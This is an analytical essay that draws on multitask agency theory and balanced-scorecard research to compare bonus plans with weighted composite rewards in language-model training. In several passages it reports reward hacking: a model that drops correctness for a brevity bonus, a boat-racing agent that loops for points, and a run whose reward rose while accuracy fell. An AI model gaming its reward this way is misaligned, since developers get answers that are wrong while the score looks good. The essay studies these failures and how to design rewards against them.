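# Balanced scorecards and multi-metric bonus plans as precedents for AI rewards with several weighted terms

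## Bonus plans with several measures and AI rewards with several terms

Many firms base managers' bonuses on several measures at once, such as profit, customer satisfaction and staff turnover, with each measure determining a stated share of the bonus. Developers of AI language models do something that looks similar late in training. They score a model's answers on several qualities, such as correctness, length and adherence to a required format. They then multiply each score by a weight, add up the results, and adjust the model so that answers with high totals become more likely. Economists and accounting researchers have spent decades studying how firms choose the shares in bonus plans and how managers respond. Whether their findings apply to AI training depends on how similar the two practices are.

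### The parts of a bonus plan

A *performance measure* is a recorded quantity that helps determine pay, and its *weight* is the share of the bonus that depends on it. The *target* is the level at which the firm pays that share in full. A *payout schedule* sets how much the manager gets for results above or below the target.

A hypothetical hotel manager's contract offers a $10,000 bonus for hitting every target exactly. Each result scores zero at or below a minimum, 100% at the target, and 150% at or above a ceiling, with straight-line interpolation between those points.

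| Measure | Weight | Minimum | Target | Ceiling | Result | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 50% | $1.7m | $2.0m | $2.3m | $1.6m | 0% | 0% |
| Guest satisfaction (out of 100) | 30% | 70 | 80 | 90 | 91 | 150% | 45% |
| Staff who stay the full year | 20% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 86% | 150% | 30% |

The last column adds up to 75%, so the manager collects $7,500 even though the hotel missed the minimum on the measure with the largest weight, and nobody broke a rule or falsified a figure.

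The manager's choices depend on the weights and on *target difficulty*, which is how unlikely the manager is to reach the level that triggers payment. Suppose that by March a profit of $1.7m already looks out of reach, while a better breakfast would easily raise the guest score. Although profit carries half the bonus, another hour spent on it earns the manager nothing. Moving effort from one task to another because the other pays better or is easier to score on is *effort substitution*. Economists study it with the *multitask model*, in which a *principal* (here the hotel's owner) wants something done and an *agent* (the manager) divides effort among several tasks according to what each one pays. A plan serves the principal well when it has high *congruity*, meaning that the weighted measures rise with effort in the same proportions as the principal's true goal.

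### The balanced scorecard

The best-known scheme for choosing several measures is the *balanced scorecard*, a set of financial and nonfinancial measures meant to cover what drives a firm's long-run results. Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and the consultant David Norton introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* in early 1992. It came out of a study group of companies that finished its work in December 1990, after several members had tried prototypes at pilot sites. Art Schneiderman had built a similar scorecard at the semiconductor company Analog Devices in 1987 and described it to the group.

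The scorecard sorts measures under four perspectives. Managers ask how the firm looks to its shareholders (financial), what matters to its customers (customer), what it must excel at (internal business processes), and how it can keep improving (learning and growth). Kaplan and Norton (1996) explain in *The balanced scorecard* that the name refers to a balance between short-term and long-term objectives, between financial and nonfinancial measures, between lagging indicators (which record past performance) and leading ones (which hint at future performance), and between outside and inside views of the firm.

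Nonfinancial measures can be useful even when owners want profit. Kaplan, in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, recalls that the study concerned companies whose intangible assets were central to creating value. Its founders believed that firms could manage these assets better only if they measured them as part of the management system. Staff skill is one such asset. Training lowers this year's profit but raises profit in some later year, so a manager who watches only this year's profit sees training as a cost.

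A firm can use a scorecard for information or for pay. When it uses the scorecard for information, the measures let managers test their own theory of the business. Kaplan and Norton's *Using the Balanced Scorecard as a Strategic Management System*, first published in 1996, describes a company that found its employees' morale correlated with customer satisfaction, and customer satisfaction with faster payment of invoices. A rough measure can still be useful for this purpose, since at worst it misleads a discussion. Once pay depends on the measure, employees can gain by exploiting its flaws.

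Some firms made that move quickly. An oil company that Kaplan and Norton call Pioneer Petroleum tied 60% of its executives' bonuses to four separately weighted financial results: profitability, operating costs, cash flow and return on capital. The other 40% depended on customer, dealer and employee satisfaction and on environmental responsibility. Its chief executive was delighted with the alignment this produced, though that is weak evidence that the plan worked. Kaplan and Norton were more careful. They asked whether a firm has the right measures and reliable data for them, and they pointed out that under a weighted sum a unit can earn a large bonus by overachieving on a few objectives while falling far short on others, as with the hotel manager's $7,500.

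Their preferred remedy was to set minimum thresholds on a critical subset of the measures and pay no bonus to anyone who missed one. They also reported that some firms had moved away from formulas after adopting the scorecard, because executives who discussed it regularly knew their managers well enough to judge them directly. One company based half the bonus on a three-year financial target and half on a subjective assessment of the other three perspectives. Letting a supervisor decide after the fact how much each measure counts is called *discretionary weighting*. Many users don't tie the scorecard to pay. In a 2020 survey, 88% of respondents used it to manage the execution of strategy, but only about 30% used it for personal goals and incentive pay.

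### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, gives the name George W. Bush and then rambles about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

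Developers call the further training *post-training*, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, some procedure scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers here call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and they call the score the *reward*.

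The scores come from two main sources. A *verifier* is a program that checks the answer. In the simplest case, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A *reward model* is a second neural network that developers train on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and it then predicts how people would judge new ones. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) calls the reward model a learned judge and the verifier a program as judge. The verifier is harder to fool on what it checks, but it checks nothing else. The reward model covers qualities nobody can write a test for, such as tone, but it makes mistakes. Lambert describes the reward in this kind of training as at best a proxy for the real objective.

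The update rule that matters most here is *GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each answer against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

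Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. The result $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. Say the model writes four answers and a verifier passes only one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (The *DeepSeekMath* team used 64 answers per question.)

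But developers rarely want just one quality. Training increasingly combines rule-based checks, task-specific evaluators and learned reward models, according to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so developers must combine the scores. Each score is a *reward term*, the formula that combines them is the *aggregation rule*, and the resulting number is a *composite reward*. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *primary term*, which represents the main goal, such as correctness, from *auxiliary terms* for secondary qualities such as brevity. They say most teams treat the aggregation rule as an engineering choice and tune it separately for each project.

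The risk is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the specified reward while doing worse on what the designers wanted. It can happen even when every checker works correctly, as in an example from Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, one of which asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the arithmetic in 205 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and got the right answer, 4. They then added a second reward for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, the model gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

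Li and colleagues use a formal definition of a hackable reward from earlier work by Skalse and others. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average on the true objective. The reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J(\pi) < J(\pi')$ and $J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$, meaning that a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward but lowers performance on the true objective. The definition doesn't cover whether training will actually make that change, which can be hard to notice while it is happening. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

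### The two formulas

Side by side, the plan and the composite reward look like this:

$$\text{bonus} = \sum_i w_i\, m_i \qquad\qquad \text{reward} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

On the left, $m_i$ is the manager's score on measure $i$, and the sum is a fraction of the on-target bonus. On the right, $r_k$ is one answer's score on term $k$. The parts correspond as follows.

| Bonus plan | AI reward |
|---|---|
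| Owner or firm (principal) | Developer |
| Manager (agent) | Policy |
| Performance measure | Reward term |
| Weight, a share of the bonus | Weight, a multiplier on the term |
| Minimum, target, ceiling | A cutoff inside a term, such as "under 200 tokens" |
| Accounts and surveys | Verifier or reward model |
| Money | Advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update |

Some of these rows fit better than others. Weights in a bonus plan add up to 100% of a fixed sum, so a firm that raises one must lower another, whereas reward weights need not add up to a fixed total. Under GRPO, doubling all of them has no effect because the standard deviation in the denominator doubles too, so only their ratios matter. Developers also have several other ways to rescale terms before adding them. The last row is the loosest fit. A manager receives the money and may decide that it isn't worth the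 trouble, but a model receives nothing. Training uses the advantage to calculate changes to the model itself.

Writers on both bonus plans and AI rewards have made the same complaint about simply adding up the weighted measures, and they have proposed similar fixes. Li and colleagues propose a *gate*, a rule that gives credit for secondary measures only if the main one is satisfied, so a short answer earns credit for brevity only when it is also correct. With a gate on profit, the hotel manager would have received nothing. Kaplan and Norton wanted thresholds, which are stricter because they can apply to several measures, and a manager who misses any of them loses the whole bonus.

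### Contracts and reward functions

The comparison between pay and AI rewards is about a decade old in the AI literature. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses it in two paragraphs and mentions Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which studies whether a robot would let a person turn it off, likens the person to a company and the robot to its employee. The first of these papers to treat the comparison at full length was *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield.

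Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align agent and principal perfectly, but economists have long accepted that people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract for much the same reasons. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can think of every contingency, and both drafting and engineering cost money. There are also things that courts can't verify and things that no known technique can teach a learning system. The paper's example of a gap is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system circled a cluster of point-earning targets without ever finishing the race. The paper calls this sort of misspecification "routine,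 predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They conclude from the multitask model that when a developer can reward one part of a job accurately but another part only badly or not at all, a weaker reward on the measurable part may give a better overall result. For example, a self-driving car might need a modest reward for speed because courtesy to other drivers is so hard to score.

Their main claim, though, is that law, custom and the prospect of blame or guilt fill the gaps in a contract. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase because these outside norms supply an implied term. A robot whose reward counts only boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a way for machines to draw on such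 norms.

This argument rests on parallels and has not been tested in experiments. It is persuasive about why no list of reward terms will be complete, but much less helpful for predicting how a trained system will handle the omissions. The vase example suggests that people and machines may handle them differently. If managers avoid breaking vases that their bonus plans leave out, field evidence on managers will tend to understate how badly a model behaves under a reward with the same omission. A language model may do better than the box-moving robot because it has read a great deal about vases, but the 8-token answer shows that training can remove a habit the model plainly had before.

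Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted another difference between employees and AI systems. People arrive at a job with desires of their own, and economists' models are largely about overcoming them. On this view, an AI system has no such prior interests, so a designer who could write down the right reward could simply program it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this point but argue that the conflict of interest returns once training begins on a reward that differs from what the designer wants.

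The 2020 essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* is more sceptical. It tests the economic theory against scenarios of AI catastrophe and concludes that the theory's findings do not straightforwardly transfer. One reason is that the economic models' results depend heavily on details of the set-up. Another is that nearly all of these models assume a principal who knows everything the agent could do, which excludes cases like the boat circling its targets. The essay also observes that the models assume agents work for pay, but treats this as a minor problem because another resource, such as computing power, could replace the wage. That substitution is doubtful for an AI model in training, which receives no resource.

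These objections weaken borrowed theorems more than they weaken field evidence. A pattern that researchers have found among managers in real firms doesn't depend on a modeller's assumption about what the principal knows, though it may well depend on the managers being human. So researchers need to check case by case whether evidence about paid managers predicts what a trained model will do. A fair check uses the pay evidence to predict which reward term a model will come to favour and which it will neglect, then compares that prediction with the results of training runs.

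## How weights divide effort among tasks

To predict which part of a job an agent will neglect, economists look at the tradeoff the agent faces. An extra hour on one task earns something but leaves less energy for the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled this tradeoff in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why employers so often pay a flat wage, when the theory of the day implied that they should pay for results.

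### Two tasks and two weights

Take the hotel manager again and reduce the job to two tasks, controlling costs and looking after guests. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the effort that goes into each. Suppose for now that the owner can measure both efforts exactly, so that pay is a salary plus $w_1e_1 + w_2e_2$. The weights here are rates of pay per unit of effort. They don't have to add up to 100%, so the owner can raise both at once. Effort also costs the manager something:

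$$\text{cost} = \tfrac12\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2\right) + k\,e_1e_2$$

The squares make each further unit of effort on a task harder than the last. The number $k$ sets how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. At $k=0$ the tasks don't interfere. At $k=1$ the formula becomes $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2$, so the difficulty depends only on the manager's total effort. Economists call such tasks perfect substitutes.

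One more unit of cost control costs the manager $e_1 + k e_2$ and earns $w_1$. The manager keeps adding effort until the two are equal, and does the same for guest care:

$$w_1 = e_1 + k\,e_2 \qquad\qquad w_2 = e_2 + k\,e_1$$

Multiplying the right-hand equation by $k$ and subtracting it from the left-hand one leaves $w_1 - k w_2 = (1-k^2)e_1$. So

$$e_1 = \frac{w_1 - k\,w_2}{1-k^2} \qquad\qquad e_2 = \frac{w_2 - k\,w_1}{1-k^2}$$

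With $k=0.5$ the formulas give these results:

| Weight on cost control | Weight on guest care | Effort on cost control | Effort on guest care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the middle row, the weights are in a ratio of 3 to 2 and the efforts are in a ratio of 4 to 1. In the bottom row, guest care still has half the weight of cost control, but the manager puts no effort into it. Cutting its weight further wouldn't change the manager's effort, since effort can't go below zero.

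Adding and subtracting the two formulas shows why the response is so lopsided:

$$e_1+e_2 = \frac{w_1+w_2}{1+k} \qquad\qquad e_1-e_2 = \frac{w_1-w_2}{1-k}$$

Total effort depends only on the sum of the weights. The gap between the efforts equals the gap between the weights divided by $1-k$, so it is twice the weight gap at $k=0.5$ and ten times the weight gap at $k=0.9$. Weights of 1.05 and 0.95 correspond to a bonus split of 52.5% to 47.5%, which most people would call even. At $k=0.9$, they produce efforts of 1.03 and 0.03.

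The owner can get more guest care by raising the weight on it or by lowering the weight on cost control. Starting from weights of 1 and 1 with $k=0.5$, raising the weight on guest care to 1.2 increases effort on it from 0.67 to 0.93. Lowering the weight on cost control to 0.8 instead increases it to 0.80, because the manager now loses less of the bonus by shifting effort away from costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom emphasize this second method, since an owner who can't reward a task directly may still be able to reduce the reward for competing tasks.

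Tasks can also help each other. If keeping tidy accounts makes it easier to spot unhappy guests, $k$ is negative. At $k=-0.5$, an owner who pays 1 for cost control and nothing for guest care gets 1.33 units of effort on cost control and 0.67 on guest care. The sign of $k$ therefore matters as much as the weights, and a firm can't learn it from a bonus plan.

This substitution does not harm the owner if both measures are perfect. If a unit of cost control is worth $v_1$ to the hotel and a unit of guest care is worth $v_2$, the owner can set $w_1=v_1$ and $w_2=v_2$. The manager then neglects a task only when the owner would want that too. The salary determines how they share the gains.

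The pay formula is linear, with no minimum or maximum. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify this with their earlier result that, under their assumptions, the best contract is linear in the final total when an agent can adjust effort continuously and watch the results come in. They think the model fits best where pay covers a month, a quarter or perhaps a year and profit builds up from steady effort, as with piece rates and commissions. They acknowledge applying it beyond these cases because it is easy to work with.

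### A task that nobody measures

Their leading example is a school. Tests can measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores may pull teachers away from the parts of the job that tests miss. Now suppose the hotel owner has no measure of guest care, so $w_2$ has to be zero.

Real employees do some work without a bonus, but under the formulas so far, a manager who earns nothing for guest care does none of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. A simple way to add this to the hotel example is to give the manager satisfaction worth 1 per unit of effort on either task, which acts like a weight of 1 on each task at no expense to the owner.

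The next table keeps $k=0.5$ and varies the paid weight on cost control. The *surplus* is what the hotel gains, plus the manager's satisfaction, minus the cost of effort. The owner wants it as large as possible because the salary can divide it between the owner and the manager.

| Paid weight on cost control | Effort on cost control | Effort on guest care | Surplus if the tasks are equally valuable ($v_1=v_2=1$) | Surplus if guest care is worth twice as much ($v_2=2$) |
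|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the tasks are equally valuable, a weight of 0.5 on cost control works best. A weight of 1, which pays the full value of cost control, is no better than a flat salary, because the extra cost control only makes up for the lost guest care. When guest care is worth twice as much, every increase in the weight does harm, so the owner should pay a flat salary. Cost control is measured perfectly in both cases.

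In general, with no noise, the best weight on the measured task is

$$w_1 = v_1 - k\,v_2$$

Each additional unit of cost control displaces $k$ units of guest care, so the best weight on cost control subtracts the value of that lost care. If guest care were worth three times as much as cost control, the formula would give a weight of $-0.5$, meaning the owner should penalize the manager for keeping costs down. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative weight won't work if the agent can lower the measured result without effort, as any manager can by letting a few bills run up. In that case, the best weight is zero.

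Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner and a building contractor. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy, care and good advice, which the homeowner can't. They prove that the best linear contract is a fixed price with no reward for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In their proof, with any positive weight on timeliness, the contractor drops courtesy and care entirely, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. With a negative weight, the contractor drops timeliness and also works less. With a weight of zero, the contractor still does as much work as is pleasant and doesn't mind how to divide it, so follows the homeowner's wishes.

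The result depends on three strong assumptions: the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes ($k=1$), the contractor does some work without an incentive, and punctuality has no value without the unmeasured part of the work. If the first and last are relaxed, as in the hotel table, the answer is usually a weak incentive, between zero and full value. In support of the result, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that completion clauses are surprisingly rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They concede another plausible explanation: homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void a deadline.

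Instead of weakening incentives, the owner could divide the work if one person can handle the costs and another the guests, paying the first strongly for results and the second a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even when the two workers are identical. Ownership is another option. Someone who owns the hotel building bears any loss in its value, so nobody has to measure how well that person looks after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom connect this to fast food, where franchisees typically kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive.

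### Noise and risk

Few measures are exact. A guest survey depends on the manager's work and also on the weather and on who happens to reply. Write the measure as $e+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, and take one task on its own, with $k=0$. A larger weight now makes the manager's income more uncertain. A manager who dislikes uncertainty, to a degree $\rho$, needs extra salary of $\tfrac12\rho\sigma^2w^2$ to put up with it. (The expression is exact when the noise follows a normal curve and the manager's risk aversion doesn't change with wealth.)

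The manager chooses effort $e=w$, so the surplus is $vw - \tfrac12w^2 - \tfrac12\rho\sigma^2w^2$. It is largest where $v - w - \rho\sigma^2w = 0$, which gives

$$w = \frac{v}{1+\rho\sigma^2}$$

Suppose cost control and guest care are each worth 1 to the owner and don't interfere with each other. If $\rho\sigma^2$ is 0.25 for the accounts and 4 for the survey, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The owner values the two tasks equally, so the weights are not a ranking of the owner's priorities.

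This formula can also arise without risk aversion. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that an agent's ability to manipulate a measure can have the same effect as noise. Suppose the manager can inflate the survey by an amount $x$, for instance by pestering happy guests to fill it in, and that this takes $x^2/(2s)$ of effort, so inflating it is easier when $s$ is large. The manager chooses $x = sw$, which wastes $\tfrac12sw^2$ of effort, and the best weight becomes $v/(1+s)$. This is the earlier formula with $s$ in place of $\rho\sigma^2$. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a 1989 newspaper report about a South Carolina teacher who gave test answers to a geography class to improve a performance rating.

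Noise in one measure also changes the best weight on another. The table again uses $k=0.5$, with satisfaction of 1 per unit and both tasks worth 1. The accounts measure cost control perfectly, and the survey of guest care gets noisier with each row.

| $\rho\sigma^2$ of the survey | Weight on cost control | Weight on guest care | Effort on cost control | Effort on guest care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
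| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| No survey | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The accounts are an equally good measure in every row, yet their weight falls by half. If the owner kept it at 1 while cutting the weight on the survey, the manager would shift effort away from the guests even faster. The most general lesson of the multitask model for anyone choosing weights is that the right weight on a measure depends on the quality of all the other measures that compete for the same effort.

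Sometimes the owner does better by giving up on a task. If we remove the manager's satisfaction from the example and keep a weight of 1 on cost control, the survey needs a weight above 0.5 before the manager puts any effort into guest care. With $\rho\sigma^2=1$, a survey weight of 0.5 requires the owner to pay 0.125 in extra salary but produces no guest care. The owner gets a surplus of 0.5 from cost control alone, compared with 0.42 from the best plan that induces effort on both tasks.

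It is doubtful how far real firms behave as though risk matters in this way. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, finds only weak evidence that incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments, which is the usual test. This is a reason to trust the noise formula less than the substitution formula, although the version with manipulation doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk.

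### Congruity and distortion

So far each task has had its own measure, but most real measures respond to several tasks, and to some much more than others. In 1989, Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar worked out the weights for a simpler case, in which several noisy measures reflect one kind of effort. They define a measure's *sensitivity* as the change in its average for one more unit of effort, and its *precision* as the inverse of its variance. When the measures' errors are unrelated, each measure's best weight is proportional to its sensitivity times its precision.

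Suppose a hotel tracks service effort through a survey score, which rises 2 points per unit of effort and has a variance of 4, and through repeat bookings, which rise by 1 per unit and have a variance of 1. Dividing each measure's response by its variance gives 0.5 for the survey and 1 for bookings, so bookings get twice the weight even though they respond half as strongly. How much the owner cares about either measure doesn't affect the weights, because there is only one kind of effort and the bonus only has to track it with as little noise as possible.

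When there are several kinds of effort, a second problem is congruity. A measure can be precise and sensitive and still pull effort in the wrong proportions. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie analysed this problem in 1994, and George Baker called the failure *distortion* in papers from 2000 and 2002.

Suppose cost control and guest care each add 1 per unit to the hotel's long-run value, and again $k=0$. This year's profit rises by 2 for each unit of cost control but only 1 for each unit of guest care, because much of the benefit of happy guests arrives later. If the owner pays a rate $w$ on profit alone, the manager chooses efforts of $2w$ and $w$. Changing $w$ scales both efforts but keeps their ratio at 2 to 1, while the owner wants 1 to 1. The owner does best with $w=0.6$, which gives efforts of 1.2 and 0.6 and a surplus of 0.9. If the owner could choose the manager's efforts directly, they would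 be 1 and 1, and the surplus would be 1. This is called the *first-best* outcome.

The ratio of those two surpluses, 0.9, is a measure of congruity. For a measure that rises by $a_1$ and $a_2$ per unit of the two efforts, it equals

$$\varphi = \frac{(v_1a_1+v_2a_2)^2}{(v_1^2+v_2^2)(a_1^2+a_2^2)}$$

Baker describes congruity geometrically, with one arrow for the effect of effort on value, here (1, 1), and another for its effect on the measure, here (2, 1). Baker's index is the cosine of the angle between them, and $\varphi$ is the square of that cosine. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, extends this approach to a weighted set of measures. A measure that rises with cost control and is unaffected by guest care has a congruity of 0.5. One that rises with cost control and falls equally with guest care has a congruity of 0, and its best weight is 0.

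A measure's congruity depends on how it changes with the manager's effort, not on how closely it correlates with value. The number of flights into the local airport may track a hotel's value closely from year to year, but the manager can't affect it, so paying a bonus on it would achieve nothing.

Competition between tasks makes distortion worse. The formula for $\varphi$ assumes $k=0$. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* generalises it to other cost functions and shows how specific the original is to its setting. At $k=0.5$ the congruity of the profit measure drops from 0.9 to 0.75. The best rate on profit is then 0.5, which pays 1 for cost control and 0.5 for guest care. Those were the weights in the bottom row of the first table, where the manager did no guest care. How distorted a measure is therefore depends on how the tasks compete as well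 as on the measure itself.

Precision and congruity can conflict. Suppose the owner could also commission a yearly valuation of the hotel that responds equally to both efforts, so its congruity is 1, but is so noisy that $\rho\sigma^2=4$. A plan based only on the valuation yields a surplus of 0.33, against 0.9 for one based only on profit, which is exact but distorted. When the plan uses both measures and $k=0$, the best weights are 0.57 on profit and 0.05 on the valuation. As Budde reports, Datar, Kulp and Lambert proved in 2001 that even a highly sensitive and perfectly congruent measure need not get a high weight. An owner who gives most of the weight to the measure that best represents the goal can easily end up with a poor plan.

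### The dispute over balance

The economist Michael Jensen thought that a balanced scorecard, at least as its inventors presented it, couldn't solve the distortion problem. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he complains that it gives managers "no score", meaning no single number for how they have done. A scorecard can easily have two dozen measures, and it gives managers no rule for trading one off against another. Jensen's remedy is a single score that fits the organisation's strategy, though for lower levels he doesn't expect that score to be the firm's value.

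Suppose a better breakfast would cost the hotel $40,000 and raise its guest score by 3 points. A bare list of measures that includes profit and guest satisfaction doesn't settle whether to go ahead, but the hotel's bonus plan does. While profit and guest score are both between their minimum and their target, $6,000 of profit is worth 1% of the bonus and one guest point is worth 3%, so a guest point adds as much to the bonus as $18,000 of profit. Three points add as much as $54,000 of profit, which is more than the breakfast costs, so the manager will buy it. The owner benefits only if three points bring the hotel more than $40,000 over the years, and whoever chose the weights of 50% and 30% may never have checked whether they do.

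Kaplan, defending the scorecard, accepts that a firm can't base managers' pay on a set of unweighted measures. But he disputes the idea that one number is enough to manage by, comparing it to flying with a pilot whose only dial shows an average of fuel, altitude and distance to other planes. He and Jensen disagree less than it seems, since both want something that fixes the trade-offs among measures once pay is at stake. The remaining question is whether a weighted scorecard can fix them correctly.

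Jörg Budde, an economist at the University of Bonn, proved that it can under certain conditions. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent can't rearrange effort to change one measure without changing another measure or the principal's goal. Profit alone isn't balanced in the hotel, because moving one unit of effort from guest care to cost control raises profit by 1 and leaves long-run value unchanged. The manager then earns more without adding any long-run value.

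Now add a guest score that rises by 1 per unit of guest care and doesn't respond to cost control. The same move raises profit and lowers the guest score, so it no longer changes one measure alone, and the pair is balanced. With a weight of ½ on each, pay depends on

$$\tfrac12(2e_1+e_2) + \tfrac12e_2 = e_1+e_2$$

which is exactly the hotel's long-run value. Budde's theorem is that a balanced set always admits such weights, so a linear plan based on it leads the agent to the first-best efforts. If in addition no measure duplicates information in the others, which Budde calls *minimality*, every measure must carry some weight.

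A balanced scorecard with badly chosen weights can do more harm than leaving out the extra measure. With weights of 0.25 on profit and 1 on the guest score, the manager's efforts are 0.5 and 1.25, and the congruity of the plan is about 0.84, which is worse than the 0.9 from profit alone.

Budde uses the theorem to counter Kaplan and Norton's worry that a weighted sum can reward lopsided results. In his model, a balanced scorecard with the best weights can reward such results only by luck. If a firm finds itself rewarding lopsided results that come from misdirected effort, it should therefore check its measures and formula before setting thresholds for a whole group of measures.

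That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The principal's goal and every measure rise linearly with effort. The cost of effort is quadratic, though Budde notes that redefining the tasks can absorb interactions like $k$. Pay is linear in the measures, which rules out the minimums and ceilings in the hotel's plan. Agent and principal are both indifferent to risk, so noise in a measure causes no loss. The parties can write every measure into an enforceable contract, and the principal has found the best weights. In another paper, Budde names tractability as the main attraction of this kind of model, which is a reason to use it but not evidence that firms resemble it.

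Budde's statement of the theorem also omits the minimality condition, which the claim about first-best efforts needs. Suppose the hotel tracks cost control in two identical reports and doesn't track guest care. No rearrangement of effort can change one report alone, so the pair passes the test for balance, but no weights on the two reports will induce guest care. The proof works once duplicates are excluded.

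A more serious doubt is how much the definition of balance assumes. When no measure duplicates another, a scorecard is balanced exactly when the goal can be written as a weighted sum of all its measures, so the theorem comes close to restating its premise. If the hotel's value also depended on staff training, and no measure responded to training, the scorecard of profit and guest score would not be balanced, however sensible it looked. Budde recognises that a firm will normally have fewer measures than its managers have tasks, and that such a set of measures generally can't induce the ideal efforts. He still finds it plausible that a scorecard would do so, because its designers aim to represent the firm's long-term goals. But designers with that aim can still fail if even one valuable task affects none of the measures.

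Budde relaxes the assumption that every measure can be written into a contract. A court can check audited profit but may have trouble verifying a guest survey. If the owner can't put the guest score in the contract, the formula can use only profit, at a rate of 0.6, and the manager chooses efforts of 1.2 and 0.6. The owner might instead promise a discretionary bonus. For the promise alone to produce the ideal efforts of 1 and 1, the bonus must cover the manager's whole cost of effort, which is 1. But an owner who breaks the promise loses only 0.1 of surplus a year from then on. The manager can believe the promise only if those future losses are worth at least 1 to the owner today, which requires a yearly discount rate of 10% or less.

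Budde's better arrangement keeps the formula on profit and adds a small promised bonus for the part of the ideal effort that the formula misses. The ideal efforts cost the manager only 0.1 more than those the profit formula already induces, so a bonus of 0.1 is enough, and the promise stays believable at discount rates as high as 100%. The owner pays the bonus if the manager reaches a target on an index that puts a weight of $+0.5$ on the guest score and $-0.1$ on profit. The weight on profit is negative because the formula already pushes cost control too far. The calculation assumes that the owner can see exactly how the manager affected each measure. With noise, the bonus would have to be bigger, which would make the promise less believable, and Budde leaves that case to later research.

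Both versions also assume that the owner knows how much each task adds to each measure and to the hotel's long-run value. The weights of ½ and ½ were calculated from those numbers. Without the numbers, even an owner with a perfectly balanced scorecard couldn't tell whether ½ and ½ were better weights than 0.25 and 1.

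## How firms choose measures and set their weights

Even if a board cannot calculate its weights from the multitask model's formulas, it may still adjust them as the formulas imply, for instance by relying less on profit where profit reveals little about a manager's work. To test this, researchers record which measures each firm's bonus plan contains, and sometimes the weights, and check whether differences between firms follow differences in noise and congruity. This comparison can show whether weights vary in the predicted direction, but not whether any firm's weights are the best ones, since nobody observes the best weights.

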